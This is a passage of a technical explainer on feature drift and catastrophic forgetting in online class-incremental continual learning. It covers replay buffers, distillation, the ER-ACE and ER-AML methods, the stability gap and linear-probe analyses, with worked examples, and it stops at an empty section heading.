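# Feature Drift and Forgetting in Online Continual Learning, and Distillation as a Remedy

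## Learning from a stream, and what it means for features to drift

Continual learning means training a model on data whose distribution changes over time, with the aim of adding new knowledge without overwriting the old. Neural networks do this badly. A network that has learned to recognise some classes of image, and then trains only on other classes, soon fails on the first ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens partly because of feature drift, in which the network's feature vector (its internal description) for the same image changes as training goes on. One family of remedies, distillation, limits this drift by training the network to reproduce its own earlier outputs or features.

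Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed drastic forgetting after only a little training on new data. This was a surprise. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones. A shortage of capacity does not explain the forgetting, because the same network learns both tasks when their examples are mixed together.

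### The online, class-incremental setting

In online continual learning, data arrive as a stream of small labelled batches. Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues (2021), in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning*, describe a strict version in which the distribution behind the batches can switch suddenly and without warning, and the learner gets no task identifier in training or testing. A task here is a stretch of the stream with a stable set of classes. Memory and computation stay bounded however long the stream runs, and each example arrives once. In offline continual learning, by contrast, the learner receives all of a task's data at once and can train on it repeatedly until convergence.

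In online continual learning, each example arrives once, but the model may update its weights on it several times. Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, used batches of 10 images and trained on each batch three times before moving on for Split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that researchers divide into tasks, and nine times for the similar but larger Split TinyImageNet. They also distinguish task labels from task boundaries, because a method may receive no task label for any example and still need to know when one task ends and the next begins. Papers that describe their setting as online can differ in the number of passes over each batch or in the task information they provide, which makes their accuracies hard to compare.

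A second distinction concerns what the network must decide at test time. Suppose it first learns pianos and guitars, and later saxophones and violins. In the class-incremental setting, it must choose among all four instruments. In the task-incremental setting, it is told the task, so it only has to tell a piano from a guitar, or a saxophone from a violin. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) ranks the task-incremental setting as the easiest of those it defines. When the task is known, each task can have its own output layer, or even its own network, and separate networks can't interfere with each other. The class-incremental learner has a single output layer for all classes, so it must in effect identify both the task an input came from and the class within that task, even though it never saw classes from different tasks side by side.

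*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the setting with handwritten digits. The stream contains zeros and ones first, then twos and threes, and so on up to eights and nines. At every point, the network should recognise all the digits that have appeared so far. Without countermeasures, accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero, because the network classifies every image as one of the two most recent digits.

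### Replay from a small buffer

The standard countermeasure is experience replay, which keeps a few past examples in a buffer and trains on them alongside the new ones. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple loop that takes 10 incoming examples and 10 random ones from the buffer, makes one weight update on all 20, and then selects which of the new examples to store.

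Many methods use reservoir sampling for that last decision. The first $M$ examples fill a buffer with $M$ places. When the $n$-th example arrives after that, the learner draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is at most $M$, the new example overwrites the one in that place; otherwise the learner discards it. The new example therefore enters the buffer with probability $M/n$. With 500 places, the 1,000th example has a 50% chance of entering and the 10,000th has a 5% chance.

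The falling probability is what keeps the sample fair. Just before the $n$-th arrival, each earlier example is in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$. The newcomer displaces any particular stored example with probability $1/n$, so each earlier example remains with probability

$$\frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{M}{n},$$

the same as the newcomer's own. At every moment the buffer is a uniform random sample of everything so far, and the rule needs to know neither the length of the stream nor where the tasks change. It also scales down well when the buffer is still large in absolute terms. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) applied it to reinforcement learning with 900 million frames of experience, and found that cutting the buffer from 450 million frames to 5 million increased forgetting only slightly.

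A uniform sample is balanced across classes only on average, so a very small buffer can miss some classes entirely, and those classes get no replay. Chaudhry and colleagues tested buffers on Split CIFAR-100 with 85 classes and an average of one stored example per class. At that size, a random sample misses any particular class with a probability of a little over a third. Reservoir sampling reached 53.1% average accuracy, compared with 56.2% for a buffer that reserves equal space for each class and 40.6% with no buffer. With 13 examples per class, reservoir sampling did better, at 68.5% compared with 64.3% for equal space. These figures are from 2019 and use the task-incremental setting. In the class-incremental setting, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues measured 28.2% for replay with 2,000 stored images on the full 100 classes. The two experiments differ in other details, but most of the gap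 probably comes from having to choose among all the classes at once.

Training repeatedly on the same few examples can help when the model also trains on new data. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with rotated digits and a buffer of ten images. Training on those ten alone lowered accuracy on the first task from 85% to 40% because the model overfitted. When they added the second task's data, the new examples acted as a regulariser, and accuracy on the first task was higher than with no replay. The exception was when the two tasks nearly contradicted each other, as when an upside-down 2 resembles a 5. In that case, adding the new data lowered accuracy from 40% to 30%.

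### Drift and two kinds of forgetting

The network has two parts. The feature extractor $f$ is every layer except the last, and it turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $f(x)$. The head $W$ is the last layer, which is linear. It has one row of weights per class, and the dot product of each row with the feature vector gives that class's score, or logit. The network picks the class with the highest logit. Training on new classes changes $f$ as well as $W$, so the feature vectors of old inputs change too.

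Feature drift over one update is the distance

$$d_t(x)=\lVert f_{t+1}(x)-f_t(x)\rVert,$$

where $f_t$ is the feature extractor before the update and $f_{t+1}$ the one after. Caccia and colleagues measure it this way, after scaling feature vectors to unit length, which means that they count changes of direction and ignore changes of length. For drift over a longer stretch, *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares the current features of a fixed set of old inputs with their features at the moment when the network had just learned that task. The choice of starting point matters: movement before that moment is learning, not forgetting.

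Forgetting is a loss of accuracy, and there are two places to look for it. Write $A_{i,j}$ for the network's accuracy on task $j$ after it has trained on everything up to task $i$. Output forgetting is

$$A_{j,j}-A_{i,j},$$

the accuracy on task $j$ just after learning it, minus the accuracy now. For feature forgetting, freeze $f$, discard the head, and train a new linear classifier on the features of task $j$'s examples. This is a linear probe. If $A^{*}$ denotes the probe's accuracy, feature forgetting is $A^{*}_{j,j}-A^{*}_{i,j}$. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the two quantities shallow and deep forgetting and subtract in the opposite order, so that their losses come out negative. Chaudhry and colleagues start from the best earlier accuracy on the task instead of the accuracy just after learning it. The probe is a diagnostic instrument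 and no remedy, because it needs the old training data, which an online learner has mostly thrown away.

In the class-incremental setting, output forgetting also includes accuracy lost because classification gets harder as classes are added. Telling a zero from a one is easier than telling a zero from nine other digits, so accuracy on the first task would tend to fall even if the network forgot nothing. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues report a separate measure, cumulative forgetting, to correct for this.

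A small example shows that drift and the two kinds of forgetting need not occur together. In a two-dimensional feature space, every image of class A has the feature vector (1, 0), and every image of class B has (0, 1). The head uses the first coordinate as the score for A and the second as the score for B, so accuracy is 100%.

Suppose that later training makes the two features swap places. Each has moved by $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The head now labels every A as B and every B as A, so accuracy is zero. But the classes are as far apart as before, and refitting the head, which exchanges its two rows, restores accuracy to 100%. Output forgetting is therefore total even though there is no feature forgetting. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) makes the same point about full-sized networks, where reordering the features that enter the head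 ruins the measured accuracy without destroying any knowledge of the data.

Suppose instead that both features move to (0.7, 0.7). Each has travelled $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.7^2}$, about 0.76, little more than half as far as in the previous case. Every image now has the same feature vector, so any head must give images of A and B the same scores, and with equal numbers of each, no classifier on these features can beat 50%. This smaller movement does permanent damage because the features no longer contain the information needed to tell the classes apart. The old head's accuracy is misleading too, since it is higher here (50%) than in the previous case (zero).

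So the size of the drift limits the loss but does not measure it. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) proves that a correctly classified example can become misclassified only if the movement of its features, together with any change in the classifier, is enough to erase its margin. The margin is the lead of the right class's score over its nearest rival. In the example above the margin is 1, and with the head held fixed a feature must move at least 0.71, to the point halfway between the classes, before the lead disappears. A shorter move cannot change the prediction, and whether a longer one does depends on its direction. A move from (1, 0) to (3, 0), for example, covers a distance of 2 and only makes class A easier to recognise.

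In practice, drift and forgetting often occur together. *One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026), whose method trains one small add-on module across a whole sequence of tasks, varied the strength of a penalty that holds old features in place. Across these settings, more drift in the first task's features was strongly associated with more forgetting of that task after 20 tasks. This makes drift a useful warning sign in that setting, though the evidence comes from one method on one image benchmark. Testing whether the old classes are still separable requires a probe.

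### Distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network, the student, to match the class probabilities of a large one, the teacher. These probabilities carry more information than a label. Given a picture of a BMW, the teacher assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between them reflects what it has learned about how similar the classes are.

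Such small numbers barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues soften them with a temperature $T$. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$, the probability becomes

$$q_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At $T=1$ this is the usual conversion of logits into probabilities, and higher temperatures flatten them. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 turns probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 into 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14.

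The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With $p$ for the teacher's softened probabilities and $q$ for the student's,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's for each class, then averages over the classes using the teacher's probabilities as weights. It is zero when the student and teacher assign identical probabilities, and it grows large when the student assigns almost no probability to a class to which the teacher assigns a high probability.

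One of the 2015 experiments bears directly on continual learning, although it had a different purpose. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training data, so the student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave that class on images of other digits. Most of the student's errors occurred because the constant offset for class 3 in its head was much too low. After they raised the offset, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A teacher's outputs can thus pass on knowledge of a class that is missing from the data, as old classes largely are from the incoming part of a stream. Learning from a stream is harder, though, because this student saw all nine other digits, thoroughly mixed.

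In continual learning the teacher is usually an earlier state of the same network. A general form of the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+L_{\text{replay}}+\lambda\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q),$$

where the first two terms are the ordinary classification losses on incoming and stored examples. The factor $T^2$ offsets the shrinking of the gradients at higher temperatures. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the past binds: at zero the method is plain replay, and at a very high value the network hardly departs from its teacher's outputs. The inputs for the last term can come from the buffer or from the incoming batch. A method can also compare feature vectors in place of probabilities, for instance by their squared distance, and then the penalty falls on feature drift itself.

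van de Ven and colleagues classify all of this as functional regularisation, since it constrains what the network computes and leaves the individual weights free. They note how close it is to replay; the main difference is that the targets come from the network or a copy of it, where replay uses stored labels. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) divides the work between the two when training language models. Replay there serves to carry knowledge between tasks, and a divergence of the same form serves only to keep the model stable. Attempts to make distillation do both jobs made both results worse. The online setting adds a practical difficulty, in that a method which saves its teacher at the end of each task needs to know when a task has ended.

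Choosing $\lambda$ means balancing stability against plasticity, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes how a system with too much plasticity keeps losing what it knew, while one with too much stability cannot learn anything new. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) observed the effect of too much stability in artificial networks. Anchoring an old representation during replay suppressed drift, but the networks then learned later tasks less well.

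## The task switch on Split CIFAR-10: why old features move abruptly

Feature drift is uneven. Caccia and colleagues tracked the features of old classes as new classes entered the stream, and found that ordinary replay displaces these features within a few updates.

The main test bed was Split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose ten classes are split into five tasks of two classes each. The first task is airplanes and cars, and the second is birds and cats. Each task has 10,000 images. The learner takes them in batches of 10 and adds 10 replayed images to each batch, so a task lasts 1,000 updates. In the experiment on the task switch, the buffer could hold 20 images per class, or 200 in all.

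### The first hundred updates

Caccia and colleagues trained a slimmed-down ResNet-18, a standard image network, on airplanes and cars. They then continued from that same state into the second task with each of three methods: ordinary replay and two remedies of their own. During training, they plotted the features of held-out images together with the class vectors, which are the rows of weights in the head, one per class. The paper calls these vectors prototypes.

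At the start of the second task, the class vectors for airplanes and cars were close to their features. The network had not yet learned about birds and cats, so their class vectors pointed in random directions, and features of such unseen classes tend to land near and between the old clusters. Under ordinary replay, training moved the compact old clusters rather than the scattered new features. By the 100th update, the class vectors for airplanes and cars were far from the features of their images, and they still did not match after 400 updates. At the end of the task, the images formed clusters by class, but the class vectors were still misaligned with them. With either remedy, the old class vectors stayed near their clusters.

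Accuracy on the first task fell along with this displacement. Replay with a small buffer did not recover the lost accuracy, but replay with a much larger one did, later in the new task.

The reason is that replay repairs the damage by relearning the stored images, and a network can relearn 20 images of airplanes without relearning the class as a whole. To check for this, Caccia and colleagues found the most similar held-out image of the same class for each stored image. The two were less alike after training with ordinary replay than after training with one of the remedies, especially for the earliest tasks. Replay had fitted the stored images but not the rest of the class. Linear probes can test whether the network has lost the information about the old classes at that point, or whether only the head's use of it has been lost.

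### Where the push comes from

The cause lies in the ordinary classification loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Write $w_k$ for the class vector of class $k$, $f$ for the feature vector of an image, and $c$ for its correct class. The logits are $z_k=w_k\cdot f$, and the loss is

$$L=-z_c+\log\sum_k \exp(z_k).$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is the probability $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_c-1$ for the correct one. The chain rule then gives the gradients on the feature and on the class vectors:

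$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}=\sum_k p_k w_k-w_c,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=p_k f\ \ (k\neq c),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_c}=(p_c-1)f.$$

Training moves the feature and the class vectors against their gradients. The feature therefore moves towards its own class vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the class vectors. Each wrong class vector moves directly away from the feature by an amount proportional to that class's probability, so it hardly moves when the probability is tiny and moves the most when it is near 1.

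At a task switch, the old classes have the high probabilities. Suppose two old classes have the class vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and two new classes, still nearly untrained, have (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). An image of the first new class arrives with the feature vector (2, 0.5), close to the first old class's vector.

| Class | Class vector | Logit | Probability among all four | Probability among the new two |
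|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | (2, 0) | 4.00 | 0.916 | – |
| Old 2 | (0, 2) | 1.00 | 0.046 | – |
| New 1 (correct) | (0.1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.537 |
| New 2 | (0, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.463 |

When all four classes are in the loss, the gradient on the feature is about (1.73, 0.09), and its length is 1.74. The gradient on the first old class vector is 0.916 times the feature, or about (1.83, 0.46). With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on such an image moves that class vector from (2, 0) to about (1.82, −0.05).

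The features of old images move too, even though this calculation includes no old images. The network can only shift the new image's feature by changing the weights of the feature extractor, which also produces the features of old images. Old features near the new image's feature tend to move in the same direction, away from their own class vectors.

Replay pulls in the opposite direction, but weakly. For a stored image of the first old class with its feature at (2, 0), the network already gives the right answer with a probability of 0.944, so the gradient on the class vector is only (−0.11, 0). The push from the new image is about 17 times as strong. A stored image pulls strongly only after the network has begun to misclassify it.

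If the loss includes only the two new classes, the gradient on the feature shrinks to about (−0.05, 0.05), with a length of 0.07, and the old class vectors receive no gradient.

Caccia and colleagues give the same formula for the gradient, but their own losses use cosine scores, which scale $w_k$ and $f$ to unit length before taking the dot product. The numbers above depend on the new class vectors being short, so they don't apply to cosine scores. With either kind of score, though, a class left out of the loss on an image gets no gradient from that loss.

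*Online Continual Learning through Mutual Information Maximization* (Guo, Liu and Zhao, 2022) gives another reason why old features change. Cross-entropy rewards a network only for features that separate its current classes. If every dog in the first task is black and every cat is white, a network can reach zero loss with two colour detectors. When chickens and pigs of many colours arrive, those detectors are useless, and the feature extractor has to change. The paper's method therefore adds a training objective that preserves as much information about each image as possible, so that later tasks require less change. Changing which classes the loss compares would not remove this source of drift. The push on the old class vectors is different because the network could achieve the same purpose with a gentler change.

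### Keeping old classes out of the incoming loss

The main remedy of Caccia and colleagues is called experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy, or ER-ACE. It uses one loss for replayed images and a narrower one for incoming images. Let $L_{\text{ce}}(X,C)$ be the cross-entropy on a set of images $X$ when only the classes in $C$ can receive probability. The loss for each update is

$$L_{\text{ACE}}=L_{\text{ce}}(X^{\text{in}},\,C_{\text{curr}})+L_{\text{ce}}(X^{\text{bf}},\,C_{\text{old}}\cup C_{\text{curr}}),$$

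where $X^{\text{in}}$ is the incoming batch, $X^{\text{bf}}$ the replayed batch, $C_{\text{curr}}$ the set of classes present in the incoming batch, and $C_{\text{old}}$ all other classes so far. In code this takes one extra line, which sets the logits of the excluded classes to a huge negative number before computing the incoming loss. Everything else is ordinary replay with reservoir sampling. The learner needs no task label and no signal that a task has ended, and the amount of computation is the same.

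The network still has to learn to tell a bird from an airplane, and it does so through the replayed images once some birds have entered the buffer. Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform sample of the stream, so this comparison is introduced gradually. After 100 updates of the second task, the stream has delivered 10,000 old images and 1,000 new ones, so about 9% of the buffer is new and a replayed batch of 10 contains about one new image. By the end of the task, half of the buffer is new. Ordinary replay, in contrast, compares 10 new images with the old classes from the first update.

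Caccia and colleagues found that ordinary replay learned the current task fastest but lost accuracy on the old classes, while ER-ACE learned it more slowly. An earlier method, SS-IL, keeps old and new classes apart in the replay loss as well, so its training never compares a new class with an old one. It did worse than random guessing on images of the current task. Shielding the old classes therefore works only if another part of the training still compares them with the new ones, as ER-ACE's replay loss does.

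Caccia and colleagues also used SS-IL to test another explanation. In ordinary replay, each old class gets fewer training images than each new one, and this imbalance alone might explain why the new classes displace the old ones. They removed the imbalance by replaying more images as the number of old classes grew, so that all classes were equally frequent on average. With 200 stored images, ordinary replay then reached only 21.0%, compared with 26.7% without balancing, while SS-IL reached 30.3% on the same balanced stream, so imbalance is not the main problem here. With 1,000 stored images, ordinary replay reached 37.8% and SS-IL 39.1%, which fits the finding that a larger buffer can repair the displacement afterwards.

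### The same idea with distances between features

The second remedy, experience replay with asymmetric metric learning (ER-AML), acts on distances between features directly. For each incoming image $i$, the loss pulls its feature $f_i$ towards features of the same class (the positives, $P_i$) and away from features of other classes (the negatives, $N_i$):

$$L_1=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{s(f_p,f_i)}{\sum_{n\in P_i\cup N_i}s(f_n,f_i)},\qquad s(a,b)=\exp\!\left(\frac{a\cdot b}{\tau\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}\right).$$

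The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. Positives can come from the incoming batch or the buffer, but negatives must belong to classes in the incoming batch. The loss on replayed images is the usual cross-entropy over all classes, with cosine scores, and the total loss is a weighted sum of the two losses.

ER-AML allows a clean test of the cause, because the choice of negatives can be changed while everything else in the method stays the same. With 200 stored images on Split CIFAR-10, it reached 41.9% accuracy when its negatives came only from the incoming classes. When they came from all classes, including old ones, accuracy fell to 28.5%, almost as low as the 26.7% of ordinary replay, and forgetting rose from 33.6 to 56.7 percentage points. This is the strongest evidence that the interaction between untrained new features and old ones causes the forgetting.

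The drift measurements support the same conclusion, though less decisively. Caccia and colleagues measured how far the features of stored images moved in each update. Their curves show large movements at the task switches when old classes served as negatives and smaller ones when they did not. The printed numbers come from a variant of ER-AML with a different distance loss. During the second task, the average movement was 0.025 with incoming negatives, and 0.030 and 0.032 in the two comparison runs. The margins of error overlap, and an average over the whole task is a poor measure of drift that is worst in the first few updates.

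### What the remedies gain in accuracy

The paper's tables give the buffer size as $M$, which counts images per class. Only this reading fits the reported memory use. On Split CIFAR-100 with $M=100$, the network and buffer together take 35 megabytes. The network takes about 4, and 10,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels take the other 31. On Split CIFAR-10, $M$ values of 5, 20 and 100 therefore mean 50, 200 and 1,000 stored images.

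The table below gives the final accuracies on Split CIFAR-10 in per cent. In each cell, the first figure is without data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and the second is with it.

| Method | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 19.7 / 28.4 | 26.7 / 40.3 | 38.7 / 49.4 |
| ER-ACE | 35.6 / 35.1 | 42.6 / 43.4 | 52.2 / 53.7 |
| ER-AML | 30.9 / 36.4 | 39.2 / 47.7 | 52.2 / 55.7 |

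For comparison, the same network reached 62.7% after one pass over all ten classes in shuffled order.

Without augmentation, ER-ACE beats ordinary replay by about 16 points with either 50 or 200 stored images. With augmentation, its lead shrinks to 7 points with 50 images and 3 points with 200. A good part of what looked like damage from the task switch was therefore overfitting to the stored images, which augmenting those images also reduces. ER-AML still leads ordinary replay by 6 to 8 points when both use augmentation.

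The longer streams have 20 tasks of five classes each and a buffer of 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set. On Split CIFAR-100, ER-ACE scored 25.8% and ER-AML 24.3%, compared with 19.8% for ordinary replay. On Split Mini-ImageNet, which has larger photographs, ER-ACE scored 22.7%, ER-AML 19.3% and ordinary replay 18.2%. DER++, a replay method that also stores the network's old outputs, scored 15.1% and 12.9% on the two datasets. These scores are low partly because the setting allows so little training. A single pass over shuffled images gave only 19.8% and 16.7%.

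Real streams rarely switch cleanly from one set of classes to the next, so Caccia and colleagues also tested a stream with blurred task boundaries. Each class gradually became more frequent and then rarer again, with two classes per batch on average. With 200 stored images, ER-ACE reached 44.5% accuracy and ER-AML 45.6%, against 32.1% for ordinary replay. Both methods kept their lead when the overlap varied from one class per batch to five.

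When each batch contains only one class, $C_{\text{curr}}$ has a single member. That class gets a probability of 1 whatever the image, so the incoming loss is zero and ER-ACE learns only from replayed images. It still reached 32.8%, compared with 23.1% for ordinary replay. Under these conditions, ignoring the incoming images until they came back from the buffer worked better than training on them in the ordinary way. Guo and colleagues deliberately use a similar rule, computing the cross-entropy only on replayed images.

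*Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) criticises the masking in ER-ACE as conservative because it aims to prevent old features from changing. When new images of old classes keep arriving, the paper favours updating old and new features together. The criticism applies to such streams and matters less when the only old images are a few in the buffer. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026), a study of the order in which to replay stored images, still uses ER-ACE as its primary learner.

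### The stability gap

Most work on continual learning measures accuracy at the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, measured it after every update. They found that accuracy on old tasks collapses just after a new task begins and then partly recovers, a pattern they called the stability gap.

The usual measurements missed very large drops in accuracy during training. In an online run on Split CIFAR-10, replay ended with an average accuracy of 41.8%, but accuracy on every earlier task had dropped to zero at least once. In an online run on handwritten digits, the standard measure showed 5% forgetting, although accuracy had fallen by nearly 40 points within ten updates. The gap between lowest and final accuracy also grows as the tasks differ more. When each task rotated the digits by a further 10 degrees, the lowest accuracy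 on old tasks averaged 94.3%. With steps of 80 degrees, it averaged 69.2%, although final average accuracy differed by only 6.6 points between the two settings.

De Lange and colleagues explain the fall by splitting the gradient into a part from the new task and a part that protects the old ones. When a task has just ended, the network fits the stored images well, so the protective part is close to zero. The well-classified stored image in the worked example has a weak pull for the same reason. The first updates therefore follow the new task almost alone. The loss on the stored images rises only after these updates have done some damage, and replay then begins to restore what was lost.

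Distillation can have the same problem. If the teacher is a copy of the network from the end of the last task, student and teacher are identical before the first update, so the divergence between them and its gradient are both zero. The distillation loss can resist change only after the student has begun to move away from the teacher. De Lange and colleagues observed the stability gap with Learning without Forgetting, an early distillation method, and with two methods that penalise changes to important weights.

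Approximating the loss on old data more closely, with a larger buffer or a more accurate penalty, cannot remove the gap on its own, because the gap remains even when the learner trains on the full loss. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) showed this in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* by keeping all old data and training a network on old and new tasks together. On digits rotated by 80 degrees per task, the network finished with an average accuracy of 97.5%, but its lowest accuracy on earlier tasks averaged 86.7%.

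Hess and colleagues conclude that the path training takes matters as well as the solution it reaches. Other studies suggest that a path with low loss on the old task usually connects the old solution to a joint one, but ordinary gradient descent does not follow it. Hess and colleagues tried to force a better path by altering each update so that it would not conflict with the gradients of old tasks. This helped on rotated digits but lowered the final accuracy of replay on Split CIFAR-100 from 22.8% to 7.1%. They also found no clear gap in their online runs on natural images, apart from a small one after the first switch on Split CIFAR-100. The total collapses that De Lange and colleagues saw online are therefore not inevitable, and the depth of the gap depends on the training settings.

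ER-ACE is consistent with these findings, even though it changes only the loss and showed no fall in accuracy at the task switch. It departs from the joint loss rather than approximating it more closely, because it leaves out the comparison between incoming images and old classes when that comparison does most harm. This changes the route that optimization takes, as Hess and colleagues recommend.

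Contact with unseen classes also can't explain every stability gap. *Chunking* (2023) split ordinary datasets into ten random portions, each with the same mix of classes, and trained on one portion after another. Test accuracy dropped suddenly at the start of new portions even though the distribution had not changed. The optimiser may be part of the cause. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) found the gaps most evident with Adam and with momentum, two common methods that carry information from past gradients into the next update. At a switch, this stored momentum makes the weights overshoot, and resetting it often reduced the gap.

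The phenomenon also occurs outside image classification. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) lists earlier reports of it, including one in language models during continued pre-training. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven, November 2026) demonstrated it in agents that learn by trial and error.

### Smoothing the switch

If the trouble comes from an abrupt change of objective, a gradual change should reduce it. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, blend the old objective $J_s$ into the new one $J_t$:

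$$J_\alpha=(1-\alpha)J_s+\alpha J_t,\qquad \alpha=\min(k/\tau,\,1),$$

where $k$ counts the updates since the switch and $\tau$ now stands for the length of the transition. The first updates follow the old objective almost entirely. After $\tau$ updates the old objective has gone, and training proceeds as usual on the new one.

A learner that must keep its old tasks cannot let the old objective fade away, so on Split CIFAR-10 Patil and colleagues applied the gradual change to the weight of each image. The weight of new-task images rises gradually from zero to its normal value, and the weight of images that pass into the replay set changes just as gradually to its replay value. This substantially reduced the temporary drop in accuracy on earlier tasks compared with an abrupt switch.

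A larger experiment separates the effect of gradual change from the effect of keeping old data. Patil and colleagues took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adapted it to DomainNet, whose images include sketches and paintings. After an abrupt switch, accuracy on ImageNet was 14.0%. Constant replay of ImageNet images kept it at 83.9%, as did smoothing, which faded those images out gradually over the whole of training. When either method used the old images for only the first 5% of training, retention was about 50%. Retention thus depended on how long the network kept training on old images, and fading them out gradually made no difference. Smoothing did help slightly with the new task, reaching 76.4% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for constant replay and 75.9% for the abrupt switch.

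*STABLE* (2026) instead builds the protection into the optimiser, which pulls the weights back more strongly just after a task switch. In its experiments, replacing Adam with this optimiser substantially improved retention.

Loss smoothing is hard to transfer to a strict online stream because it requires knowing when a switch occurs and how long the transition should last. In two further experiments by Patil and colleagues, with 20,000 updates per task, the best transition length was 500 updates when the tasks rearranged the pixels and 5,000 when they reassigned the labels. Overly long transitions made the network worse at the new task. A task in online Split CIFAR-10 lasts only 1,000 updates.

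## Probe experiments: are old features lost, or only the classifier's use of them?

Caccia and colleagues followed a network through a task switch and found that images of the old classes still formed clusters at the end of the new task, but the class vectors in the head no longer matched them. Much of the forgetting may therefore come from a misaligned head rather than lost features. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because a handful of old examples may be enough to refit the head, whereas the network has to relearn lost features. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about how much of the forgetting comes from each cause.

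### Forgetting near the output

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared the layers of a network before and after it learned a second task. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and gave each task its own head. They trained three kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on one task and then the other, typically with 30 passes over each.

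To compare a layer's features at the two moments, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let row $i$ of the matrix $X$ hold the layer's features for image $i$ before the second task, and let row $i$ of $Y$ hold its features for the same image afterwards. After subtracting the mean from each column, the linear form of CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

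where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. (The paper prints both norms in the denominator squared, but then identical features would not score 1.) CKA runs from 0 to 1, and it is high when images that resembled each other before the second task still do so afterwards. Rotating the whole feature space or enlarging it evenly leaves the score unchanged. Two classes whose features merely swap places, as in the earlier example, therefore score 1.

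In all three networks, the layers near the input barely changed and those near the output changed a lot. In the ResNet, CKA was 0.97 for the first block of layers and 0.22 for the last.

Two further experiments linked these changes to accuracy. Ramasesh and colleagues froze the lowest layers while the network learned the second task, and it learned the task almost as well, so those layers needed little change. They also took networks that had finished the second task and restored some layers to their weights from the end of the first. Restoring the top layers raised accuracy on the first task far more than restoring the bottom ones. This second experiment is the strongest evidence that forgetting occurs mainly near the output, because it directly tests how the changed layers affect accuracy.

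The new task's untrained head adds to the damage. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained only that head for up to five passes before training the rest of the network, the model forgot less of the first task and learned the second about as well. This fits the finding that, after a task switch, old features degrade most while the new classes are still unfamiliar.

But a layer can change without losing its information. Another test trained a linear classifier to recognise the first task's classes from the activations of the whole network after the second task. The classifier reached 75.9% on the ResNet, whose own accuracy on the first task had fallen from 77.1% to 59.2%, and 80.2% on the DenseNet, whose accuracy had fallen from 86.9% to 47.5%. On untrained networks it reached only 42.0% and 44.7%, so the number of activations alone does not explain the recovery. The classifier relied more on the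 earlier layers after forgetting than before. Most of the information had therefore survived somewhere in the network, though not necessarily in the last feature vector, which is the head's only input.

CKA cannot settle the question because it measures all variation in the features, including variation that doesn't help separate the classes. Suppose the features of four images record the class in the first coordinate (1 or −1) and the lighting in the second (10 or −10), in all four combinations. If later training sets the class coordinate to zero, no classifier can recover the class from the features, but CKA between the old and new features stays above 0.999 because lighting accounts for nearly all the variation. If training sets the lighting coordinate to zero instead, the classes remain perfectly separable, but CKA falls to 0.01.

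### What a new classifier recovers

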